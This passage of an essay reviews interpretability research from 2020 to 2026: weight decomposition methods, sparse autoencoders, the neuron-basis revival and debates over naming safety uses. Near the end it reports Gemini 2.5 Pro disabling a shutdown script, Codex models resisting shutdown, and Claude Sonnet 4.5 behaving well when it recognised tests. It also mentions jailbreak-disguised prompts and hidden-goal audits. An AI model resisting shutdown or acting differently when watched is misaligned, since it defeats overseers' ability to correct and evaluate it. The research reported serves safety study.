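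The project still reflects well on the people who ran it. They tested language models in the same paper instead of leaving that for later, and they had a standard for success. They also knew when to stop, which is relevant to anyone considering their next proposal. More data might have let them remove 90% of the connections in GPT-2 Small instead of 80%, but they did not try because even 90% would not have been enough for their purposes.

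### Taking the weights apart

Four of the same researchers tried a different approach eight months later. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) divided up a network's weights instead of its activations. Its method, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), looks for parts that add up to the original weights. The network should need as few of these parts as possible for any one input, and each part should be as simple as possible.

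For example, the network that stores facts about dogs, prices and French in two neurons has weights that form a table with two rows and three columns, one column for each fact. The ideal parts are three tables, each with one of the columns and zeros elsewhere. They add up to the original table, and processing a message that mentions only a price requires only the price table. Standard ways of splitting up a matrix would find at most two parts, because the table has only two rows.

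APD recovered the parts in networks like this one. It also succeeded, with some errors, on a network that computes 100 simple functions with only 50 neurons, and on a version with the neurons spread over two layers. In each case the researchers thought they knew the right answer, and they had to tune the method carefully to find it. They had to choose roughly how many parts the network would use at once, which nobody would know for a language model. Each part also took up as much memory as the whole network.

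Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, addressed both problems five months later. Their method (SPD) splits each table of weights into very simple parts. For every input, it also predicts each part's importance, *g*, between 0 and 1. During training it multiplies each part by a random number between *g* and 1. A part with an importance of 0.4 might keep anything from 40% to 100% of its strength, while a part with an importance of 1 stays as it is. Training then tries to make the following total as small as possible:

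*L* = *F* + β₁*R* + β₂*R*′ + β₃*M*

| Term | What it measures |
|---|---|
| *F* | The average squared difference between the original weights and the sum of the parts |
| *R* | How much the network's output changes when the parts are at their random strengths |
| *R*′ | The same change when only one layer at a time uses the random strengths |
| *M* | The sum of *g*^*p* over all the parts, where *p* is a positive number |

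The β values set how much each term counts. *M* pushes every importance towards 0, and *R* counteracts this whenever weakening a part would change the output.

Leaving unneeded parts in at random strengths prevents a useless lookup table from passing the test. Such a table would have a separate part for every training sentence that reproduces the right output for that sentence, plus one more part to make the total correct. It would pass if the test always removed all the unneeded parts together, but it fails when some of them stay in at partial strength, because they interfere with the output.

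SPD passed a test that APD had failed. The researchers took a network with five features and two neurons and inserted an extra step that leaves the activations unchanged. SPD found the seven parts they expected, five for the features and two for the extra step, even though it had room for many more. This is slightly better evidence than recovering a familiar answer, because a method that splits things too finely would have failed.

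SPD and APD also gave different answers about the network with 100 functions. APD split the network's second table of weights into 100 parts, one for each function, while SPD identified the table as working as a single block. Bushnaq and colleagues believe a badly chosen setting made APD's answer wrong. The researchers designed the task but were not sure how the network would carry it out. Even in a toy model, the supposedly known answer may be partly a guess, and a method that matches it can still be wrong.

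### From toy networks to language models

By the summer of 2025, the largest network that SPD's developers had decomposed had 51 neurons in three layers and computed 102 functions. A funder would have seen quick progress on problems the team had named in advance, but no evidence from a language model.

That evidence came in April 2026, after most of the work had moved to Goodfire. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, took apart a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. Their new method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), minimises

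*L* = β₁*A* + β₂*R* + β₃*M* + β₄*Q* + β₅*F*

The two new terms are *A* and *Q*. *A* is like *R*, except that the method searches for the most damaging strengths instead of choosing them at random. *Q* penalises parts that the network needs too often, because such a part may be doing two unrelated jobs.

The method found about 10,000 active parts, and the model used an average of 205 of them for each token. Many had a recognisable role, and some spanned several attention heads, which older methods had struggled to break down. But a model restricted to the parts rated as important was only as good as the original had been after 8 to 12% of its training. The search for damaging combinations could only weaken parts that supposedly did not matter, yet the gap between the two models' predictions (measured by KL divergence, which is 0 when they are identical) grew from 0.83 after 20 steps to 40.2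 after 320.

The team accepts that no useful decomposition would survive every attack, because even unused parts have tiny effects that an attacker could combine. They still want much more robustness than this, but don't know how much is enough.

The researchers also edited the model by hand, changing a part that helped complete emoticons so that the model would write a surprised face. Ordinary fine-tuning, the baseline, did the same job with fewer side effects when given 947 examples. With ten examples, it had fewer side effects than the hand edit on nearby text but more elsewhere. The researchers had picked this task because the model seemed to have a few parts devoted only to emoticons, so other edits would probably be harder.

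In a forum post also titled *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the team wrote that the approach was "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale". It had advanced well beyond 51 neurons, but the model still had only about 28 million parameters, excluding the tables that represent words. On the same count, GPT-2 Small, on which the Local Interaction Basis had failed two years earlier, has about 85 million.

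An independent group soon tried the method on larger models. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, applied VPD to one table of weights in each of three models. To check whether the parts meant anything, they showed a language model four pieces of text on which a part was active and one from a different part, and asked it to find the intruder. Guessing would be right 20% of the time:

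| Model | VPD | Cao and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 37% | 68% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 20% | 62% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 22% | 57% |

On the two larger models, VPD's parts were about as meaningful as random ones. This failure is not decisive, because Cao and colleagues were comparing VPD with their own method, and they trained VPD on single tables, whereas its developers had trained it on a whole model at once. But when Cao and colleagues tried a setting more favourable to VPD, it still scored close to chance on the larger models.

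Their alternative to VPD links each part to a feature in the model's activations, and trains the parts to reproduce the output of their own weight matrix instead of the whole model's output. They have applied it to all 72 weight matrices in GPT-2 Small, which suggests that researchers can find meaningful parts in the weights of larger models. But the new method leaves out the terms that trained VPD's parts to be removable in any combination, because those terms had mixed or negative effects in the group's tests. The 2025 toy results supported a method with such a term, so they only indirectly support the one that now works on larger models.

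| Method | Date | Largest network its developers took apart |
|---|---|---|
| Local Interaction Basis | May 2024 | GPT-2 Small, without useful results |
| APD | January 2025 | 50 neurons computing 100 functions |
| SPD | June 2025 | 51 neurons computing 102 functions |
| VPD | April 2026 | A language model with 67 million parameters |
| Cao and colleagues' method | September 2026 | All of GPT-2 Small, and one table in Qwen-3-8B |

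A funder in January 2025 would have been right to doubt that APD itself would ever work on a language model. The better reason to fund the work was that the team had identified what was stopping APD from doing so, and experiments on toy networks took so little compute that the team could find out within months whether a change had helped.

### Trusting what researchers see

Much of the evidence for these agendas comes from people looking at things such as a fractal, a diagram of connections or a list of texts on which part of a model is active. Olah and Jermyn defend this kind of evidence in *Reflections on Qualitative Research*, a 2024 Anthropic essay. Researchers in a mature field often have a few rival hypotheses and can choose between them by measuring one number, but interpretability researchers may not have thought of the right hypothesis yet. A physicist in the 1800s who listed possible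 sources of the Sun's energy would have left out nuclear reactions, and no measurement designed to choose between the listed sources would have corrected the omission.

Precise numbers can also create false confidence if they don't measure what matters. The four datasets in Anscombe's quartet have the same averages, spread and correlation but look completely different when plotted. Olah and Jermyn describe a similar problem with a change to how Anthropic's team trained feature dictionaries. The summary statistics looked promising, and the researchers didn't realise the numbers were misleading until they examined the features.

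The essay's test for a trustworthy observation is the "signal of structure", a pattern so detailed that it cannot be noise or a product of the instrument. Robert Hooke's discovery of cells through a microscope did not depend on how many uninteresting objects he had looked at first.

An obvious objection is that researchers see the structure they hope to see, and Olah and Jermyn concede that it is very easy to fool oneself. Most findings in interpretability are much less striking than Hooke's cells. If a researcher looks through 200 features, and each has an independent 2% chance of seeming meaningful by accident, the chance of finding at least one convincing example is about 98%. The Local Interaction Basis produced a feature in GPT-2 Small that was most active on the word "Hawk" in the name of a graphics card and on surnames beginning with H. But the texts on which the feature was moderately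 active had nothing to do with either. Redwood had found a similar problem when it tested the usual explanation of induction heads.

A detailed pattern can also be real but have a different source from the one researchers assume. Olah and Jermyn give the example of saliency maps, pictures meant to show which parts of an image a network is using. Some look impressively structured mainly because the original image was. The Mess3 fractal has a milder version of this problem. It was far too intricate to be noise, but researchers needed the less striking experiment, and a numerical result, to show that a network was tracking more than the chances of the next letter.

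The essay is therefore more convincing about how to find hypotheses than how to confirm them. A team that spots a pattern can write down what it thinks the pattern means and have someone who doesn't know the answer check it on new examples. The intruder test takes little effort, but it has the weakness Olah and Jermyn warn about. A part of the model that is active on every comma would pass easily and still explain almost nothing about why the model behaves as it does.

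## Progress on an agenda's own measure: sparse autoencoders

Olah was already comparing interpretability to early microscopy in 2020, when he, Nick Cammarata and four colleagues published *Zoom In*, an essay about the neurons of the image classifier InceptionV1. They made three claims, all of which they called speculative: features are the basic units of neural networks, weights connect features into circuits that people can understand, and similar features and circuits form in different networks.

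Most of the circuits they showed were tidy, but one was strange. A neuron in the middle of the network detected cars by responding to windows above wheels. In the next layer, the network seemed to spread the car feature over several neurons that mainly detected dogs, rather than refine it in a single neuron. The researchers called this superposition and guessed that sharing neurons saved space. A car and a dog seldom appear in the same part of a picture, so a later layer could use the whole set of neurons to distinguish them.

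If they were right, studying neurons one at a time would make little progress, because a network could pack its features into neurons in many equally good ways. The essay's only evidence was a single circuit.

### Five features in two dimensions

In September 2022 Anthropic's *Toy Models of Superposition* showed that a network can learn to store features like this. The main toy network computes

*x*′ = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*Wx* + *b*)

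Here *x* is a list of features, each between 0 and 1. *W* squeezes the list into fewer numbers, *W*ᵀ expands it again, and ReLU sets negative totals to zero. Training makes *x*′ as close to *x* as possible, and errors on important features count more. The network that stores dogs, prices and French in two neurons works this way.

In one version, the network had to represent five features with two numbers. When every feature was always present, it kept only the two most important. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. When each was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, with their directions forming a pentagon. Overlap causes errors only when features occur together. With five independent features, two or more coincide in 81% of inputs if each is present half the time, but in only 8% if each is present 10% of the time.

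This was good evidence that superposition is possible and that it is useful under certain conditions. But the researchers had created those conditions by using a fixed list of rare features and a layer with too little room for them. That layer also only stores information, so it resembles a language model's residual stream (the running list of numbers that every layer reads and adds to) more than the model's neurons, which do computation.

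Neurons with several meanings weren't conclusive evidence of superposition either. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes three other ways they can arise. In the simplest, the features are perpendicular but don't line up with the neurons. Suppose a dog adds (0.71, 0.71) to the activations of two neurons and a price adds (0.71, −0.71). Both neurons respond to both features, but there are no more features than neurons, and the features don't interfere. The Local Interaction Basis was designed for networks like this, and its failure on language models made this explanation less likely.

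The most direct early evidence from language models was mixed. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) trained classifiers to detect features using only a few neurons. In early layers, the classifiers needed combinations of neurons, as superposition would predict, but in middle layers some features seemed to have their own neurons.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

If features do overlap, researchers need some way of separating them. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) takes a model's activations *x* and computes

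*f* = ReLU(*Ex* + *b*)

*x*′ = *Df* + *c*

The list *f* has one number for each entry in a large dictionary, and *x*′ is an attempt to rebuild the original activations from those entries. Training adjusts *E*, *D*, *b* and *c* to minimise

*L* = ‖*x* − *x*′‖² + *α*Σ*fᵢ*

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activations. The second penalises using many entries at once, and *α* sets how much that counts.

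Suppose an SAE has an entry for each of the three directions in the dog-and-price network, with *α* = 0.1 and *c* = 0. Each row of *E* is twice the entry's direction, and each number in *b* is −1. A message about a dog has activations (1, 0). The dog entry is then 2 × 1 − 1 = 1. The other two come to −2, which becomes 0. The SAE rebuilds (1, 0) exactly, so the loss is just the 0.1 penalty for using one entry.

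A message about a dog and a price has activations (0.5, 0.87), and this SAE does badly on it. There are two ways to improve:

| What the SAE reports for a dog and a price | Rebuilding error | Cost of entries used | *L* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, as with the weights above | 1 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Dog and price, each at 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| A new fourth entry, "dog with a price", at 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

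A researcher wants the second row, but training favors the third because it uses fewer entries. The dictionary now contains a combination instead of its parts, and the dog entry does not activate on a message that mentions a dog. Researchers have found versions of both problems in real SAEs and call them composition and absorption. Anyone who looked only at *L* would think the dictionary had improved.

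### From 512 neurons to 34 million features

In October 2023, Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* applied this method to a one-layer language model and split 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features. A rater scored neurons and features out of 14 on how much sense they made, without knowing which was which. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could form no hypothesis about it, and the median feature scored 12. According to the paper's forum version, descriptions written by a language model also predicted activations better for features than for neurons, and switching a feature on changed the model's output in predictable ways.

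Anthropic's *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components* called uninterpretable neurons "a serious roadblock" that the new method might get past, and described mechanistic interpretability as one of the company's longest-term bets on safety.

Seven months later, *Scaling Monosemanticity* reported results from Claude 3 Sonnet, a model Anthropic was selling. The researchers trained three dictionaries on the residual stream halfway through the model, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. In each dictionary, fewer than 300 features were active on a typical token, and these accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. One feature responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to pictures of it. About 65% of the features in the largest dictionary never became active.

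By mid-2024, a funder would have seen sparse autoencoders go from being tested on a toy model to being applied to a commercial one in under two years. Few speculative agendas have moved that far so quickly. But the published measures were how well the dictionary rebuilt the model's activations, how few features it needed for each one, and how sensible those features looked. None of these measures showed that the features were the ones the model used, or that knowing them helped anyone do something they couldn't do before.

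### What the usual statistics hid

That July, Bushnaq (2024) estimated in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* how much ability a model loses when researchers replace one layer's activations with the version rebuilt by an SAE and let the model continue. By this estimate, a model with one of the best SAEs in one layer usually predicted text only as well as a model trained with less than a tenth or a hundredth of the compute. Tracing a circuit through several layers would require several SAEs, and the model might lose even more ability.

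Papers made the damage from using an SAE look small by comparing it with the damage from deleting the layer altogether. Suppose a model has a loss of 2.0, deleting a layer's activations raises it to 10.0, and replacing them with the SAE's reconstruction raises it to 2.4. By this measure, the SAE "recovered" 95% of the loss. But if every tenfold increase in training compute lowers the loss by 0.3, a rise of 0.4 cancels the gain from more than twenty times as much compute.

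Leo Gao, who had trained large SAEs at OpenAI, basically agreed and said the usual score was misleadingly high. Nanda thought the point seemed true, though converting losses into compute is difficult, and guessed that SAEs could still be useful. Any funder could have acted on this warning, because it only required putting a number that researchers already had on a different scale.

Tests on artificial data with known features later revealed a worse problem. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* reports that three of four leading SAE designs found only 7 to 9% of the true features, although those designs accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data. This is compatible with the small example above, where an SAE rebuilt the activations perfectly from the wrong entry.

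Features that looked sensible were not conclusive evidence either. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) recall a neuroscience study in which standard methods found signs of social emotions in the brain scan of a dead fish. Similarly, SAEs and several other interpretability methods can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. An explanation of a trained network may still be right, but researchers need to show that it is better than what the same method produces for a random network.

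### DeepMind's test

By early 2025, researchers were testing SAEs on tasks that people cared about for other reasons. Kantamneni and Engels (2025) used SAE features to classify text under difficult conditions, such as very few examples or wrong labels, where a good SAE ought to help most. This did not consistently beat ordinary methods. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the team added that newer SAEs reconstructed activations better but were no better for classification. The team had repeatedly seen promising results disappear once it tried hard to find a strong baseline.

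At Google DeepMind, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested SAEs on detecting whether a user wants something harmful. They reasoned in their March 2025 report that if SAEs were going to help with very ambitious goals later, they should already make something possible that was difficult without them.

The team used a nine-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, with 4,046 training prompts and a separate set of 3,850 prompts from other sources. They disguised some harmful requests with jailbreaks, such as asking the model to play a character. They also made some alarming prompts harmless, for example by asking only how many words a dangerous request contained. Two of the jailbreaks and two of the methods for making prompts harmless appeared only in the second set, so a detector that had merely memorised the tricks in the training prompts would fail there.

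The baseline was a linear probe, which multiplies every activation by a learned weight and adds up the results. An SAE probe does the same with a few dictionary features. The researchers had expected the SAE probe to do better on unfamiliar prompts, because a detector built from a few meaningful concepts should pick up fewer accidental patterns.

| Detector | Result |
|---|---|
| Linear probe on the activations | Nearly perfect, even on unfamiliar prompts |
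| One SAE feature | Could not fit even the training prompts |
| About 20 SAE features | Did well on familiar prompts but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones |
| SAE features after extra training on chats | Closed about half the gap to the linear probe |
| Linear probe on the rebuilt activations | Significantly worse than on the original activations |

The SAEs did help in one way, by revealing that harmful and harmless training prompts differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets. The team removed those differences, which probably helped the linear probe, since it might otherwise have relied on them. The researchers thought they could have found the problem without SAEs, given more time.

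Sam Marks of Anthropic objected that even a perfect SAE might do worse in this comparison. He thought the experiment tested whether detectors generalise better when they depend on a few sensible concepts, which is not a claim about SAEs. Another commenter pointed out that a model's concept of harm may differ slightly from the one in the labels. On this view, a fairer test would be whether SAE features predict what the model does next, such as refusing a request.

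These are good objections to the probes with few features, but they do not explain the last row of the table, where the probe could use everything and still did worse. The SAE had lost information about harmful intent before any concepts were chosen.

Nanda replied to Marks that this experiment was only one reason for a broader change of mind. Several other practical tests had failed, problems such as absorption kept appearing, and the few successes seemed contrived or were limited to discovering things. The team lowered the priority of basic SAE research as part of a wider change of strategy at DeepMind, and speculated that the field had invested too much in that research. But the team didn't call SAEs useless, and it encouraged work on their specific faults. Matryoshka SAEs, for example, seemed to reduce absorption and composition with a fairly small change to training.

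The researchers best placed to defend sparse autoencoders tested them against linear probes, which take little compute, and published the result. That was about 18 months after the first sparse autoencoder work on a one-layer model, and the field made much of its investment in between. Linear probes were already a standard tool in 2023, so somebody could have run a smaller version of the test then.

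### What SAEs are still for

Researchers in 2026 mostly use SAEs to find things worth investigating. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), a set of informal reports from June, describes the usual routine. Staff notice a worrying conversation, look up which features were active in it, and find some that represent something more general, such as distress or the model's awareness that it is being tested. They can then look for the same features in other conversations, or trace what activated them.

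The routine is laborious because even a short conversation can produce thousands to millions of feature activations, many of them about grammar. One experiment therefore trained an SAE on activations averaged over a whole turn. When a model wrongly answered 95 to a puzzle about the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it, the ordinary SAE's strongest features were about arithmetic and digits, while the averaged SAE's strongest feature was about incorrect answers to number puzzles. A language model judge preferred the averaged features as a full description of a turn 77% of the time. But the averaged features were worse for picking out a turn from a set of ten, with 74% accuracy against 95% for the ordinary features, because they lose specific words.

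This is a smaller role than many people had hoped for. In the exchange with Marks, one researcher compared SAEs to clustering, a standard way of sorting data into groups, which can suggest hypotheses without revealing the model's true concepts. Marks had always treated SAEs that way, but accepted that anyone who had wanted a complete and accurate list of a model's concepts needed to revise their views substantially. People still build SAEs, and Neuronpedia hosts them for newer open models, including Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5.

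### The neurons again

Until October 2026, the usual criticism of SAEs was that they separated overlapping features badly. Cammarata then questioned whether the neurons had needed separating at all. Cammarata and Olah had found the car-and-dog circuit together in 2019. Cammarata writes that it was the only circuit of its kind they ever showed or Cammarata ever saw, and as far as Cammarata knows, nobody has published another. If the network were storing cars among the dog neurons, something in a later layer would have to read them back out, but nothing does.

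The neuron that responded to both cats and cars also has a more ordinary explanation. Cammarata thinks it detects a V shape that both share, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting.

Cammarata also trained improved versions of InceptionV1 that differed in size by a factor of 300. This experiment is useful because the two theories predict different results. If superposition is right, neurons in a smaller network should each respond to more unrelated things. Cammarata reports that the smaller networks instead had neurons for broader categories, such as one for all cars where a larger network had several for different kinds. However, an image classifier may not have to represent enough things to need superposition, and a language model very likely represents far more.

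For language models, Cammarata relies on preliminary audits of Alibaba's open model Qwen3-32B. A neuron's activation in this model can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and Cammarata treats these as two "poles" that may have different functions. About 90% of poles had one main function, often with minor related ones, and about 7% had two related functions. Cammarata's team did not yet understand the remaining 2 to 4%. In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI counted only about 1.7% of neurons as interpretable by its most generous measure.

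Most of the difference depends on what counts as one job. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Another responds to the Titanic and, more weakly, to voyages and steam engines. Cammarata calls this pattern recursive generalization and considers it much less worrying than arbitrary packing, because someone can follow how each meaning grew out of the last. That seems right when researchers have watched the neuron during training, but if they have only a list of texts, they can usually find a connection when they look for one. Cammarata warns that the percentages change with the threshold and should not be taken as precise.

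### The companion study

More careful measurements followed on 10 November in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). The paper examines Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few specialised groups of neurons called experts. Setting the weakest 92.2% of expert activations to zero for each token raised the loss by only 2.9%.

The team then had AI agents write a short description of each neuron studied. A judge given the description could tell a passage that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. When the researchers replaced a neuron's strong activations with ones predicted from its description, they undid 73% of the repairable damage caused by removing the neuron. Agents could also write texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a sample of ten billion tokens.

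The 73% is the most informative of these results, because the test behind it requires a description to predict how strongly a neuron will be active on each token and measures whether that matters to the model. The 95% is less impressive, because if a neuron responds to Colorado, almost any description that mentions the American West will separate its texts from random ones. The results are also strongest where activations are strongest, and the team accepts that some neurons have unrelated meanings.

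*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) looks at what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron in Llama 3.1 is active for both a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. These inputs seem unrelated, but in both cases the neuron adds the word "John". An earlier automated description of the neuron did not mention the name. In the sampled cases, neurons added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

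Whether the John neuron has a single function depends on why someone is studying it. The neuron is easy to describe, but a company using it to detect when its model is helping to crack passwords would get false alarms from Bible study discussions.

Shone and Dunlap also tried neurons on safety tasks, and *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* reports a result much like DeepMind's. Neurons detected harmful text better than keyword searches did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, the same kind of baseline that outperformed SAEs. Neurons were about as good as trained methods for steering a model's behaviour, and they helped an auditor find hidden behaviour in altered models. They also have the advantage over SAEs that nobody has to train a dictionary first.

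### The critics

Three well-known researchers responded coolly to Cammarata's essay. Chris Potts of Stanford described it as little more than a hunch. ARC's Jacob Hilton estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of the best models' workings, and thought the essay gave the public an unrealistic picture. Nanda thought the work was interesting but didn't greatly change the overall outlook. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026), he also thought it used the word "readable" too loosely. Cammarata agreed that some readers had gone too far and that how much combinations of neurons matter was still an open question.

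The most specific criticism came from a group that repeated part of the companion study on 23 open models. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, allowed the loss to rise by the same 2.9% and counted how many neurons each model had to keep per token:

| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
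| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons but many more in total. In Gemma 3, the share falls from 37.9% to 21.5% as model size increases. The companion study's figure of about 8% also leaves out the neurons that Qwen3.6 uses for every token. When inneratom-ai included those, the same procedure kept about 18%.

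Each of the 286,000 neurons could still have a single job, but their number makes that claim less useful. A person who reads one neuron description per second would need more than three days to get through a single token. Goodfire's answer is to have AI agents do the reading, but someone then has to check the agents. The group plans to test the 90% figure by labelling neurons.

The choice of text also matters. In one post, testingthewaters asked which documents Goodfire had used and suggested harder ones, including jailbreaks, gibberish and patterns the model has to learn from the prompt. testingthewaters also proposed that people should learn more about what the model will do from an explanation than from reading the prompt. The label "Colorado" on a neuron that is active on a text about Colorado does not meet this standard.

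*I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* (Linsefors, 2026) offers a way to reconcile much of the evidence. Linsefors expects something like superposition in the residual stream, where a model has far more to store than there is room for, but not in the neurons, where overlapping features would create too much noise for reliable computation. VPD, the method for taking weights apart, supports this a little, because it found fewer active parts in the MLP layers than there are neurons. If Linsefors is right, the toy model of 2022 described the residual stream fairly well, and researchers were mistaken to extend it to neurons. The dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet would then have addressed a real problem, even though the one-layer work that led to them did not.

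Some of the evidence for neurons is older than the essay and came from elsewhere. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) repeated a well-known case study that had used a relative of SAEs, and got similar results with plain neurons. It still describes neurons as generally harder to interpret than dictionary features, but favours getting as much as possible out of neurons first because learned dictionaries have drawbacks of their own.

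### Goodfire's interest

Goodfire sells interpretability, so it benefits if people think large models are easy to interpret. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, spoke to Goodfire several times in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI was trying to understand how its AI had caused security breaches. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's work during the talks. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Goodfire as one of four outside organisations that would examine OpenAI's models and safeguards.

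Goodfire had also made money from the opposite view. Its *Understanding and Steering Llama 3* called SAEs the most successful tools of their kind, and the company offered customers a way to steer models with them until it retired the service in February 2026, as AI Engineer notes. Goodfire therefore has a stake in interpretability working, more than in any one theory of how it will work.

The measurements may still be right, and anyone can check them because the models are open. inneratom-ai did so within three weeks. The results from Shone and Dunlap are somewhat reassuring, though Anthropic is one of Goodfire's backers. The 90% figure deserves the most caution for now, because it comes from the company's own preliminary audit and depends on judgement.

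### A check for 2020

Researchers could have tested the car-and-dog explanation when they published it. They had all of InceptionV1's weights and had found every other circuit in *Zoom In* by following weights from one layer to the next. Following them one layer further would have shown whether any neuron picked out cars from the pattern across the dog neurons. They could also have removed the car signal from those neurons and measured whether the network got worse at recognising cars. The tests would probably have taken weeks at most. If Cammarata's account is right, they would have found no such neuron and no drop in car recognition.

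A funder could have asked for a second example of superposition without understanding the network. InceptionV1 has thousands of neurons, and a network that uses superposition to save space should do so in many places.

A negative result in 2020 would have weakened the case for moving away from neurons, but it would not have shown that neurons in language models were readable. Real evidence against their readability came in 2023, when a careful rater could make no sense of most of the neurons examined. But the model had only one layer, and automated descriptions at the time mainly recorded what activated a neuron. The equivalent check in 2023 would have been to rate neurons in a larger model by what they added to the output as well as by what activated them. Researchers could already do this on a small scale, but they didn't have agents that could run experiments on thousands of neurons, and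 much of Goodfire's evidence depends on such agents.

The field probably did leave neurons too early, in that too few researchers kept studying them. Pursuing SAEs was reasonable in 2022, when superposition was a plausible theory with an elegant toy model and a method that researchers could build in months. The case for abandoning neurons was much weaker. It rested on one untested circuit and, later, some discouraging scores from a very small model. By Kitcher's reasoning, a few groups should have kept studying neurons even if most people expected them to fail. Some did, but their work attracted far less attention than SAEs, and nobody re-examined the car circuit until one of the original researchers did.

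## Whether an agenda must name its safety use in advance

Researchers had been improving sparse autoencoders for about 18 months before DeepMind's team tested them against linear probes on a practical task. Nanda and several colleagues concluded that researchers should decide much earlier what their work is for. Others think requiring this would discourage the most valuable work, because nobody can foresee what a deep discovery will be good for.

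An agenda's claim to be relevant to safety has three parts: a problem it would help with, someone who would use the result, and an advantage over simpler methods. A plan to "understand how models represent goals" has none of them. Suppose the team instead proposes a tool to find goals that a model hides from its developers. The staff who audit models before release would use it, and it would have to find goals they'd miss if they only questioned the model.

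A new tool can be useful even if it exposes fewer models than the existing method. If questioning exposes 80 out of 100 models with hidden goals, and the tool exposes only 50 but includes 15 of the 20 that questioning missed, auditors should still want the tool. Using both would expose 95, though the auditors would also have to count the false alarms.

### The case for deciding early

In December 2025, Nanda, Smith and colleagues recommended starting from a "North Star", a goal that would clearly help people prepare for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. They cannot yet experiment on future systems, so they also choose a proxy task that they can measure on today's models. Success at a good proxy task would make them more confident that they had moved closer to the North Star.

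For example, the larger aim might be to find hidden goals in powerful future systems. As a proxy, one group can train a model to have a secret goal and ask a second group to discover it. Researchers have tried this, but the proxy was imperfect because the investigators had a dataset that included some obviously suspicious training documents, so they could do much of the investigation with a clever text search.

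A single prediction can also serve as a proxy task. For example, researchers who thought that one direction in a model's activations controlled whether the model refused harmful requests could predict that removing that direction would make the model comply.

The DeepMind team wants its work to be useful within about ten years, and especially values results that would arrive in time if AGI is two to five years away. But it would give much the same advice if AGI were 20 years away, because it thinks research with regular feedback progresses faster.

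The team also tells researchers to try the simplest methods first. In one of its own investigations, Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems in a simulated computer terminal. It sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down, even when asked to allow the shutdown. The researchers read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused by two conflicting instructions. When they stated that the shutdown took priority, the model always complied, so they never needed to look at its activations. The research group Palisade later found that some Codex models occasionally resisted even with this clarification, so confusion may not explain every case.

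Researchers set a time limit for curiosity-driven work in advance, usually aiming for two weeks. When the time is up, they look for a task that would show whether their findings are real, ideally after talking to someone outside the project. They may extend the limit once. If they still have no such task, they should move on.

One project that Nanda's team supervised began by comparing a model trained to reason step by step with the ordinary model it came from. The two differed mostly at the start of certain sentences, such as those where the reasoning model wrote "Wait" and went back over its work. The ordinary model could continue fairly well from "Wait", so the researchers guessed that it could backtrack but didn't do so at the right times. They then ran a test that nobody had planned at the start, using the reasoning model only to determine when the ordinary one should backtrack. This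 recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance.

The advice counts most against agendas that begin with small networks, as ARC's, Timaeus's and Apollo's did. Nanda's team doesn't consider toy models or GPT-2 Small good places for open-ended exploration, because a finding may be a quirk of the network studied, so it expects projects on these models to have a convincing goal and proxy task. It would still welcome a complicated method from singular learning theory, or from any other ambitious agenda, if the method verifiably worked.

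### Steering Claude Sonnet 4.5

The team's main example is an audit by Jack Lindsey's group at Anthropic. Nanda also used it to open his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, the day after the post came out. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests and found that the rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly dropped to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and it behaved well when it recognised one.

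Lindsey's group responded with a steering vector, a direction that researchers add to or subtract from a model's activations to change its behaviour. They can make one by running the model on two prompts that differ mainly in whether the situation is a test, then subtracting one set of activations from the other. If the activations are (3, 1) for the test and (1, 1) for the real situation, the vector is (2, 0). Subtracting it from an activation of (3, 4) in a later test gives (1, 4). When the group subtracted its vector from Sonnet 4.5's activations, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%.

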